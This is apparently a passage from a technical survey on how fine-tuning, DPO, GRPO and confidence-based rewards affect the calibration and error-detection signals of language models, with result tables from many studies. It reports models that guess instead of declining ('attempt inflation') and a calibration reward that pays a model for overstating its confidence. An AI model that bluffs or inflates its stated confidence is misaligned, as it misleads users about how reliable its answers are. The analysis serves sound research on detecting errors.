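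Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated in nearly every test. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as the largest ones. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and they were usually overconfident, meaning that their 50 samples agreed on an answer more often than that answer was correct. Semantic entropy relies on disagreement between samples to detect errors.

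Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and the one after supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the one that had also gone through DPO was much worse. The theory would suggest this pattern, since supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO drops it.

Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers (chain-of-thought) also upset calibration on the maths problems, but it made base models underconfident. Their most common answer on GSM8K was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones, the model's confidence is only 0.6 even though its most common answer is right. A warning would then be a false alarm for someone who takes the majority vote, but fair for someone who samples only once, because a single answer is wrong 40% of the time. Reasoning had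 no fixed effect on calibration, since instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute poor calibration to a model's inability to predict its answer before it has reasoned. To test this, they trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models to give the model's eventual answer immediately. Across 15 combinations of model and answer style, calibration was worst where the add-on did badly, which was in the chain-of-thought cases and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This supports their explanation, although only on GSM8K and in one model family.

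None of these evaluations reports an AUROC. The results show that tuned models are often overconfident, but an overconfident model could still generally assign higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, so its errors may be no harder to detect.

### Token entropy at each stage

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured token entropy directly on nearly the same Mistral lineage, whose final version is called Zephyr. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around popular misconceptions, mean token entropy was 1.175 nats for the base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. The drop from first to last is equivalent to going from an even choice among 3.2 tokens to one among 2.2. Liu computed entropy from only the ten most likely tokens, which probably understates it most for the base model.

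The spread between questions also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 0.312 nats to 0.179. If the answers' entropies are roughly normally distributed, a detector with a threshold of 1 nat would flag about 71% of the base model's answers, 57% after supervised fine-tuning and 11% after DPO. A new threshold might correct this drop. Liu did not measure how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones at each stage, so we can't tell from these figures whether the AUROC also fell.

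For sampling-based detectors, Liu drew ten answers to each of the 200 questions and counted how often all ten fell into one group. Liu grouped the answers by comparing their letter pairs, as a rough stand-in for comparing their meanings.

| Model | All ten answers in one group | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
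| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO and verifiable rewards | 0.5% | 9.31 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 5.5% | 7.27 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.0% | 7.87 |

The table only weakly supports Liu's conclusion that DPO, not supervised fine-tuning, causes the loss of diversity. In the Mistral lineage, the conclusion rests on eight questions against three, and the mean number of groups fell about as much in the supervised stage as in the DPO stage. In the Tulu 3 lineage, the later training raised the number of groups. The large effect is in Qwen3-14B, but Alibaba hasn't published a version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so nobody outside the company can tell which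 stage produced it.

Token entropy also drops after tuning in models other than Mistral. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, compared base and tuned versions from three families on four tasks. They report the branching factor, which is the exponential of the entropy per token and gives the effective number of tokens the model chooses among at each step. It was lower for the tuned version in every comparison. For example, it fell from 1.23 to 1.16 for Qwen3-8B on maths and from 9.49 to 1.71 for Gemma-3-12B on sentence completion. The tuned models generally wrote longer outputs, which complicates comparing averages.

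Cheng and colleagues also found that differences in token entropy predicted differences in the meaning of the outputs almost three times as strongly in tuned models as in base models, which is mildly encouraging for detectors. Tuning may remove much of the uncertainty over wording and leave entropy that depends more on content. They didn't check answers for errors, so this result doesn't show whether a detector would benefit.

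### When all the samples agree

Liu also ran a larger test on 790 TruthfulQA questions. For 40% of the questions, all the sampled answers fell into one group. On these questions, sampling methods had an AUROC of 0.500, while token entropy had 0.603.

Semantic entropy scores 0.500 on these questions by definition, because it is zero for every question and so every comparison is a tie. Token entropy's measured score on them is low. Both methods also scored low on the other 60% of questions, with 0.587 for token entropy and 0.572 for semantic entropy. Token entropy still gives some signal where sampling fails, but it is a poor detector throughout TruthfulQA.

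The share of questions on which sampling fails is much less certain than the 40% suggests. Grouping the same answers by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) raised it to 79%. Grouping answers with models that judge whether one implies another, as in the original semantic entropy method, gave only 6% to 9% for Qwen3-14B on 200 questions where letter pairs gave 28.5%. Liu also capped most answers at 40 tokens, and in a check on 50 questions, raising the cap to 200 tokens cut the share from 32% to 8%. The paper is inconsistent about the threshold for letter pairs, since the share rises with a stricter threshold in one place and falls in another. It should fall, because a stricter threshold merges fewer answers.

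Liu, an independent researcher, worked alone and ran compressed versions of small models on one desktop-class chip. A 3-billion-parameter model labeled the answers as right or wrong, and on a sample with reference answers, its labels matched the references 77% of the time. The base and tuned versions of Qwen were tested the same way, and the gap between 1.0% and 28.5% is too large to be explained by compression or a few bad labels. I trust the percentages for particular stages less.

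TruthfulQA is also a hard case by design. A model may consistently repeat a misconception that is common in its training text, even if no later training caused this. On GSM8K, Liu's token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.724, but even there response length did better, at 0.849, and adding entropy to length barely helped.

### Errors made with confidence

A model may also give a confident wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. For these cases, they measured the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic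 entropy.

Simhi and colleagues set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain, depending on the model and the measure. Many of the same questions produced confident errors in both of the settings they tested. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap between the two sets of confident errors was 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. So measurement noise doesn't fully explain these errors.

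Instruction tuning made the errors look more certain. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability above 0.5, and about 20% of the tuned model's errors had one above 0.9. This comparison alone doesn't show whether confidence rose generally, which a higher threshold would fix, or whether probability became worse at ranking correct answers above errors. Simhi and colleagues left out every question to which the model didn't know the answer, so the 10% to 40% figure is not a share of all hallucinations.

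Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measured ranking on ordinary questions, without trick settings. They studied systems that answer only when the estimated risk is low enough. They tested semantic entropy and a correctness probe, which uses the model's activations on the question to predict whether its answer will be right. The results on TriviaQA were as follows:

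| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. Among these, the probe often gave the wrong answers a higher risk score. Semantic entropy still did well overall, scoring 0.844, far above the 0.50 to 0.55 that Liu's versions scored in the main comparison on TruthfulQA. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of that difference, which is a reason not to generalize from either set.

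Wrong answers with low entropy matter most to a system with a strict error limit. For example, if the answers with the lowest entropy are wrong 20% of the time, no threshold on entropy can bring the error rate down to 10%. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit for Ministral on biomedical questions, where entropy-based scores could not get the error rate below 15% unless the system declined to answer almost every question. Combining entropy with the probe lowered this minimum error rate. The combination also improved AUROC on all three question sets, averaged over the four models. On the hardest set, which contained medical questions, it didn't reliably help the system meet its error targets.

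The gain requires access to the model's activations and questions with known answers to train the probe. The tests covered only short answers from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Models that reason before answering pose a separate difficulty because the answer may already be settled when the model writes it. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested this with models that take images as well as text. Four of them answered the same 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The AUROC figures cover only "yes" answers and measure how well entropy separates objects the model wrongly reported from objects that were in the photograph.

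| Model | No clear answer | Wrong "yes" answers | AUROC, answer entropy | AUROC, reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0% | 51 | 0.899 | none |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 22% | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 1% | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1% | 40 | 0.675 | 0.608 |

InternVL3 reasoned on only half the questions, and its last figure covers that half. On the same half, its answer entropy scored 0.602.

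With 34 errors, chance could easily move an AUROC by 0.05, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.492 and 0.716, let alone 0.899. Singal attributes the loss to the thinking mode, in which the chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer, so the answer token's probability no longer reflects any doubt. Since GLM also reasons but keeps much of its signal, he adds that the effect depends on how the developer trained the model.

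The unanswered questions in the second column could also explain the low AUROC. The Thinking version of Qwen gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions, while no other model went above about 1%. If it was unsure about most of those questions, its remaining errors would be mostly confident ones, and the AUROC would fall even if the reasoning had not changed the probabilities. Singal's results don't separate the two effects. On a second set of harder visual questions, the same model's answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.662, so the signal isn't always absent even for this model.

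The entropy of the reasoning detected errors better than the entropy of the answer in all three reasoning models, though the margin was negligible for InternVL3. In a smaller test of the Qwen Thinking model on open-ended questions about images, reasoning entropy scored 0.733 and answer entropy 0.467. Apparently, uncertainty can still be measurable in the reasoning when it no longer is in the answer.

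Vision-language models also differ greatly in their typical entropy. *Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) reports mean token entropies of 0.51 to 0.54 for InternVL-8B and only 0.06 to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on object questions from the same benchmark. An entropy threshold set for InternVL-8B would flag almost none of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers.

### The incentive to guess

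People often lump overconfident probabilities together with bluffing, a more familiar complaint about models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* traces bluffing to how developers grade models. Most prominent benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that gives that answer when it is unsure. Developers who want good scores therefore end up with models that guess. The paper proposes changing how those benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh them.

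This argument concerns when a model answers. It doesn't imply that the guesses look certain, and in the paper's opening example they don't. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for one author's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. Semantic entropy is at its maximum when every sample disagrees, so this kind of bluff is the easiest for it to detect. The same grading can push probabilities towards certainty if a developer uses it as a training reward, but that further step needs its own evidence.

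Published guessing rates have the same limitation. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, reports how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it fails to get right. It gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). It gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). All three developers' models face much the same benchmarks, and so a similar incentive to guess, but other choices in training evidently also have a large effect on how often they do.

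Neither the argument nor the rates involve measuring logits. A detector could have a good AUROC on a model that guesses often, if most of the guesses are low-confidence ones that the detector catches. A model that rarely guesses may make few errors, but those could be high-confidence errors that a detector misses.

### Who can read the probabilities

All the measurements of entropy and calibration in this section come from models with open weights. Anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can read every probability. With closed models, the developer decides what to return, and this can differ between models from the same company. OpenAI returned token probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, on which Villani and colleagues tested their entropy detector. Liu names OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose interfaces expose token probabilities but cites no documentation for either, so it is safer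 to check whether a specific model returns them before planning a detector around it.

Partial access to output probabilities may not be enough to detect errors. An interface that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens gives a truncated entropy, as in Liu's measurements. If a company hides the reasoning and returns probabilities only for the final answer, users lose the probabilities for the reasoning, where Singal found the better signal. They can still sample several answers and compare their meanings, at several times the cost.

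### Too many differences at once

The two observations that single out DPO, Nakkiran and colleagues' and Liu's, both come from Mistral-7B and versions of the Zephyr recipe, so they are closer to two measurements of one case than to two separate cases. Tulu 3 also went through DPO, with the same setting for the strength of the pull towards the reference model, and its answers stayed diverse. But it had a different base model, different preference data and a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and any of these could be the reason.

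Base models also differ in how certain they are. In Cheng and colleagues' maths test, the Qwen base model had a branching factor of 1.23, lower than the tuned Llama model's 1.51. Qwen had therefore become this certain before tuning, the stage that the comparison was meant to examine.

Researchers usually prompt base and tuned models differently, even within one family. Nakkiran and colleagues gave base models a few worked examples, and gave tuned models the same examples in a chat format with explicit instructions on answer format. Tuned models also write longer answers, decline more or fewer questions, and get different questions wrong. Each of these differences can change the AUROC without changing how the model's probabilities relate to its knowledge. To show that a reward caused a loss of signal, someone has to train copies of one model on the same questions and change only the reward.

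## Controlled comparisons of training objectives

Xie and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They made three copies of the released Qwen3-4B and trained each for 1,600 steps on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. One copy got supervised fine-tuning, one got GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and one got DPO. On four of the tasks the model picks from a fixed menu of answers, and its confidence is the normalized probability of its pick. On the other three (GSM8K, and TriviaQA with and without supporting documents) it writes a free answer. There the confidence is the Yes/No score described earlier. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

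| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Qwen3-4B | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". The averages don't support this for GRPO, since AUROC did not change and calibration error fell slightly. GRPO looks worse only when compared with supervised fine-tuning. Later in the paper, they call the AUROC comparable and attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, because a model that gets more answers right at the same confidence has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

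That explanation fits the averages, as accuracy rose by 2.4 points and calibration error fell by 2.8, but it doesn't fit TriviaQA without documents, where accuracy hardly moved and calibration error still fell from 0.255 to 0.191. Xie and colleagues split the answers into ten equal groups by confidence, and their figures imply that mean confidence on this task fell from 0.72 to 0.50. After GRPO, the groups with 30% and 44% accuracy had average confidences of 0.00 and 0.01, while the group with 67% accuracy had 0.96. The model had learned to say No with near certainty when the chance that an answer was correct was below roughly 50%, and Yes with near certainty when it was above. This is the best policy when each correct Yes or No earns one point, regardless of the probability the model gave it.

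Although the overall AUROC did not change, it fell from 0.795 to 0.778 on the menu tasks, mostly because of AG News, a set of news articles to be sorted by topic, and rose from 0.822 to 0.851 on the Yes/No tasks. All three methods trained the copies on examples of the Yes/No question, so the copies practised the same judgement that the detector reads.

DPO's lower average comes almost entirely from GSM8K, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average over the other six tasks barely changed (0.812 to 0.811). In the DPO pairs for GSM8K, the rejected answer was always an empty string, so no pair compared a correct solution with an incorrect one. DPO could behave differently on ordinary preference data, where both answers are real.

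The starting model also matters. Xie and colleagues state that GRPO is the last training step for Qwen3 models, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a different route for the small ones, which Alibaba trained to imitate the output probabilities of larger models that had been through reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues used a later update of the 4B model, so its exact training history is uncertain. Its confidence was already so high that GRPO could add little. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, nine of the ten groups had an average confidence of 1.000 to three decimals.

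### A threshold with almost no effect

The lookup system described earlier was tested on TriviaQA and, after a lookup, kept whichever answer had the higher confidence. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed how often the system looked something up with the released model, but with the supervised copy it increased the share of questions looked up from 1.6% to 83.5%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system with the supervised copy looked up 58% of questions and gained 18.75 points of accuracy, compared with the 19.75 it would have gained by looking up every question.

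At similar lookup rates, the two models' gains were much closer. The supervised copy gained 8.3 points from looking up 19.4% of questions, and the released model gained 7.9 points from looking up 21.5%. The released model mainly lacked a usable way to adjust its lookup rate.

The model's confidence still ranked its answers, but the differences were in decimal places beyond those used in these thresholds. On TriviaQA without documents, the six most confident groups of answers all had an average confidence of 1.000, but their accuracy rose steadily from 45% to 94%. An operator with labelled answers and exact probabilities could have regained some control by setting a threshold far closer to 1, but not if their software rounded to three decimals. Calculated from the group figures, treating those six groups as ties lowers the AUROC from about 0.83 to 0.76.

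### Supervised fine-tuning as a repair

Xie and colleagues recommend a short stage of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. For free-form answers, they use self-distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and trains only on the correct ones. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%.

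The rise in AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 shows better ranking, which changing the temperature could not produce for a Yes/No score. But the training examples included Yes/No questions with the correct verdict filled in, and the tests came from the same seven tasks. In effect, Xie and colleagues trained the detector along with the model. They also applied this training stage to the released model rather than to their GRPO copy, so calling it a restoration assumes that reinforcement learning had caused the original overconfidence.

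Supervised fine-tuning can improve some detectors even when the model isn't trained to evaluate its own answers. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and tested seven detectors before and after. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the average AUROC rose from 0.815 to 0.864 for semantic entropy and from 0.815 to 0.880 for the whole answer's probability, but fell from 0.846 to 0.826 for mean token entropy. Across the three models and three question sets, the sampling and probability detectors improved on average, while the entropy detectors gave mixed results.

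Hu and colleagues found that sampling detectors did better where fine-tuning had made answers more uniform in length. When they instead prompted the original models for short answers, lengths varied as much as before and the detectors didn't improve. The cause of the improvement is therefore still unclear, and a developer who relies on token entropy can't count on supervised fine-tuning to make it reliable.

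In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on only 500 examples per task and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 0.17 to 0.30 before training, 0.06 to 0.09 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.15 to 0.24 after GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning also gave lower calibration error than GRPO on two datasets not used in training.

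However, the models in this comparison differ in more than their training objective. The GRPO models reasoned before they answered, while the supervised models answered immediately. Yaldiz and colleagues' own results show that this difference matters. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option, the model switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases and usually gave the new one a probability close to 1. This supports Damani and colleagues' and Singal's explanation that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it.

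Before any further training, between 95% and nearly 100% of the models' answers already had a probability above 0.99, based on 64 samples per question. Training with a correctness reward therefore had almost no lower-probability answers to reinforce, even if the reward had favoured them. Yaldiz and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results describe the level of confidence but do not test whether it was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

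### Overconfidence on harder problems

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* makes the stronger case against correctness rewards. Its researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems for about 120 steps and without KL regularization. They report that calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The metric is not the usual one. It is "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and the two values are averages over five maths benchmarks. The averages of the benchmark results for accuracy, both error measures and AUROC are:

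| Qwen3-8B, five maths benchmarks | Accuracy | Positive calibration error | Ordinary calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.776 |
| After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.362 | 0.263 | 0.749 |

The ordinary calibration error fell, as it did for Xie and colleagues. The study's summary gives this error as 0.248 after GRPO and the AUROC as 0.796 before GRPO, but the values above are averages of its results on the individual benchmarks. Using these averages reduces the apparent loss of AUROC from 0.047 to 0.027.

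The definition of positive calibration error also has a problem. As printed, the formula sums only some of the terms in the ordinary error, so it can never give a larger number. Yet the reported positive error, 0.362, is larger than the ordinary error, 0.263. Perhaps the researchers averaged over only the overconfident bins. If so, overconfidence became worse where it occurred, even though the total gap shrank.

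Training with a reward for correctness lowered AUROC on four of the five maths benchmarks, meaning that errors became harder to distinguish from correct answers. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so small changes there mean little, but the largest fall, from 0.759 to 0.693, was on another benchmark, a set of competition problems. The same kind of training raised AUROC on all three programming benchmarks, from an average of 0.698 to 0.767.

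Some of the overconfidence may come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) tested a related case in which models learn to state the probability of an uncertain event. In a simulation, standard GRPO ended with a calibration error of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.75. Without the division, the figures were below 0.01 and 0.82. This is probably because the division shrinks the large penalty for a confident forecast that proves wrong to the size of the many small gains. The test rewarded models for their forecasts, so the result may not apply when training rewards only correct answers.

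### Separating the answer from the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes a fix called DCPO, in which the model writes a confidence score after its answer. During training, the solution tokens receive the usual correctness signal, and the confidence tokens receive only a calibration signal. Separating the signals addresses a conflict that arises when a model is overconfident and its more confident answers tend to be right. In that case, making right answers more likely also raises average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it.

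For a stated confidence $c$, the calibration reward is

$$-\left|\,c - \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{r} + o)\,\right|$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the share of right answers in the group of samples and $o$ is 1 or 0 for the answer at hand. DCPO kept accuracy at 60.8%, level with GRPO, and brought the calibration error of the stated confidence down to 0.128. After plain GRPO, the error of the stated confidence was 0.372. Damani and colleagues' combined reward did nearly as well on calibration in the same test (0.139), but its accuracy was only 56.5%. When the researchers removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell to 57.3% and calibration error doubled.

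The reward is still flawed in principle. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time and can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. Stating 0.8 gives an average error of 0.20, while the honest 0.6 gives 0.24, so the model gets a higher reward for overstating its confidence. The study's optimality theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute error isn't one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) later tested DCPO and two similar methods and found that calibration error fell during training while AUROC got worse.

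As with the other rewards for stated confidence, DCPO's results don't show whether the token probabilities became more informative.

### Answering instead of declining

All these comparisons score the answers a model gives, but training can also change how often it answers at all. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, call a rise in answered questions attempt inflation. They argue that it can make a model look more capable when it has merely stopped saying "I don't know". Their figures match those of Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, who counted the questions that each model left unanswered on two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and FreshQA:

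| Model family | Instruction-tuned model | Model trained on reasoning examples | Model with reinforcement learning for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | none tested | 81 |

In both Qwen rows, the drop comes with supervised training on another model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning on top of that training changed almost nothing, and it is the only step in the table that continues from the same model. This suggests something other than stronger reinforcement learning, the cause Tu and colleagues give for attempt inflation. The DeepSeek row does show a large drop, from DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, but Zeng and colleagues point out that R1 is not a direct continuation of V3, so this pair can't isolate the effect of the reward.

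Most of the extra answers were wrong. The final 32B model correctly answered 3.2% of the questions that only the reasoning models attempted, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 11.4%. The 32B model therefore gave roughly 80 right answers and 2,350 wrong ones in place of about 2,430 refusals. A detector that caught two thirds of these new errors would still miss nearly 800.

AUROC alone would not reveal this. Zeng and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence, and on SimpleQA the AUROC of that stated confidence was 0.615 for both the instruction-tuned 32B model and the final one. It ranked attempted answers as well as before, but a user of the final model would have received far more errors per question asked. These figures don't involve token probabilities, but they show a drawback of training that can arise whichever signal a detector uses.

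### Scale and ranking

On this evidence, ordinary correctness rewards mainly distort the scale of confidence. Average AUROC after GRPO changed by +0.003 in Xie and colleagues' test and, for Qwen3-8B, by −0.027 on maths and +0.069 on code. AUROC fell by up to 0.066 on individual tasks, enough to matter to someone using a detector for that task, but GRPO did not reduce any probability-based detector to chance.

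Someone with labelled answers can correct much of the distortion in a model's probabilities. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content-moderation models, found that fitting a single temperature cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a two-way probability of 0.9999 becomes 0.74. The correction did not change the ranking of the items.

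Distorted probability scales also affect counts of confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the Tulu 3 and Mistral lineages through their training stages and found up to 13.7 times as many confident errors after DPO and reinforcement learning. Such a count can rise sharply when all probabilities shift upwards, even if right answers still rank above wrong ones.

Two gaps prevent these comparisons from showing that training is generally harmless to error detectors. First, none of the GRPO comparisons measured semantic entropy before and after training. Theory predicts the most damage to detectors like this one, which rely on a handful of samples, because a distortion of scale produces tied scores. Second, the Qwen models were nearly certain of their answers from the start, so an earlier stage of training may have done harm that these experiments could not detect. A cleaner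 test would start from a base model, apply only a correctness reward, and track the AUROC of several detectors on the same questions.

Results from small open models may not hold for larger ones. Most of the controlled GRPO runs used Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Yaldiz and colleagues saw no consistent trend in calibration over that range. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also tests Qwen3-14B. GRPO again lowered the ordinary calibration error on all five maths benchmarks, but the paper gives no AUROC for this model. In Zeng and colleagues' results, the direction of the change in calibration varied with model size. The calibration error of stated confidence on SimpleQA rose from 0.625 to 0.705 between the instruction-tuned and final 14B models, stayed level for the 32B pair, and fell from 0.515 to 0.324 between the two DeepSeek models.

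The results from the small models show that a correctness reward can leave the ranking largely intact. How much a large model sharpens depends on its developer's choices, which are often made for reasons unrelated to error detection. For example, when Alibaba trained its flagship Qwen3 models with GRPO, it kept their entropy steady or rising because this made training more stable.

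## Experiments that reward low uncertainty directly

Some researchers try to improve a model's reasoning without an answer key by rewarding it for being certain. They reverse the sign of a quantity that a detector reads, so that low entropy, for example, earns a reward. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more open to miscalibration and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

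All four detector signals have a counterpart among the rewards that He and colleagues list or test:

| What a detector treats as a warning | What the reward favours |
|---|---|
| Low average log-probability of the written tokens | High average log-probability |
| High token entropy | Low token entropy |
| "No" when the model judges its own answer | A favourable verdict from the model on its own answer |
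| Samples that differ in meaning | An answer that means the same as many of the other samples |

Majority voting is the version of the last reward for answers that a program can compare exactly, such as numbers.

### Gains without an answer key

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor. It rewards self-certainty, which is the average divergence between a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary $V$ and the model's next-token distribution $p_i$:

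$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{KL}(U \parallel p_i) = -\frac{1}{N|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v \in V}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_i(v)\bigr)$$

With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.51 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. Across the same three cases, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 to 0.06 nats. Entropy can't go below zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model rewarded for self-certainty can always increase its reward by making its unlikely tokens even less likely.

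For each problem the model writes seven answers, and GRPO compares their self-certainty where it would normally compare their correctness. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition maths problems. They then tested it on two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming questions (writing programs for LiveCodeBench and predicting a program's output for CRUXEval):

| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
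|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO with the most frequent answer as the key | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On maths, Intuitor came within four points of training with the correct answers, and on code it did better than that training. Zhao and colleagues explain this by noting that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar or difficult questions, so more confident answers should be right more often. A model rewarded for confidence should then learn to reason in ways that increase its confidence in its answers. An error detector depends on the same correlation between confidence and correctness.

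The gain in writing programs depended on the KL penalty. With a penalty of 0.005, the model reached 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, but with no penalty it reached only 8.1%, below its starting score. The maths results barely changed.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on five benchmarks, rewarding low average token entropy. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong high-school students.

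Models can lose marks on these benchmarks by putting the answer in the wrong format, so Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained copies with a reward for correct formatting alone. The entropy reward did better than this control in 25 of the 30 combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average over the five benchmarks was 50.2% before training, 52.8% with either the format reward or a reward assigned at random, and 57.7% with the entropy reward. Rewards that ignored certainty therefore produced about a third of the gain seen with the entropy reward.

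On four of the five benchmarks, the models trained on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. Only GSM8K had separate test questions, and there the format reward did better than the entropy reward for three of the six models. The large gains on the other benchmarks may partly reflect adaptation to those particular questions.

Prabhudesai and colleagues show that accuracy and confidence rise together during training, and take this as support for using confidence as a reward. This is limited evidence about whether an error detector would still work, because average accuracy and average confidence can both rise even if confident answers become no more likely to be right than less confident ones.

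### How certainty enters the update

Zhao and colleagues found that training on self-certainty could improve or degrade a model, depending on how they used it. When they made self-certainty the training loss itself, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The gradient of such a loss can sharpen the distribution at every token, regardless of the text's content. In Intuitor itself, self-certainty only determines which of the sampled answers become more likely, and training stayed stable.

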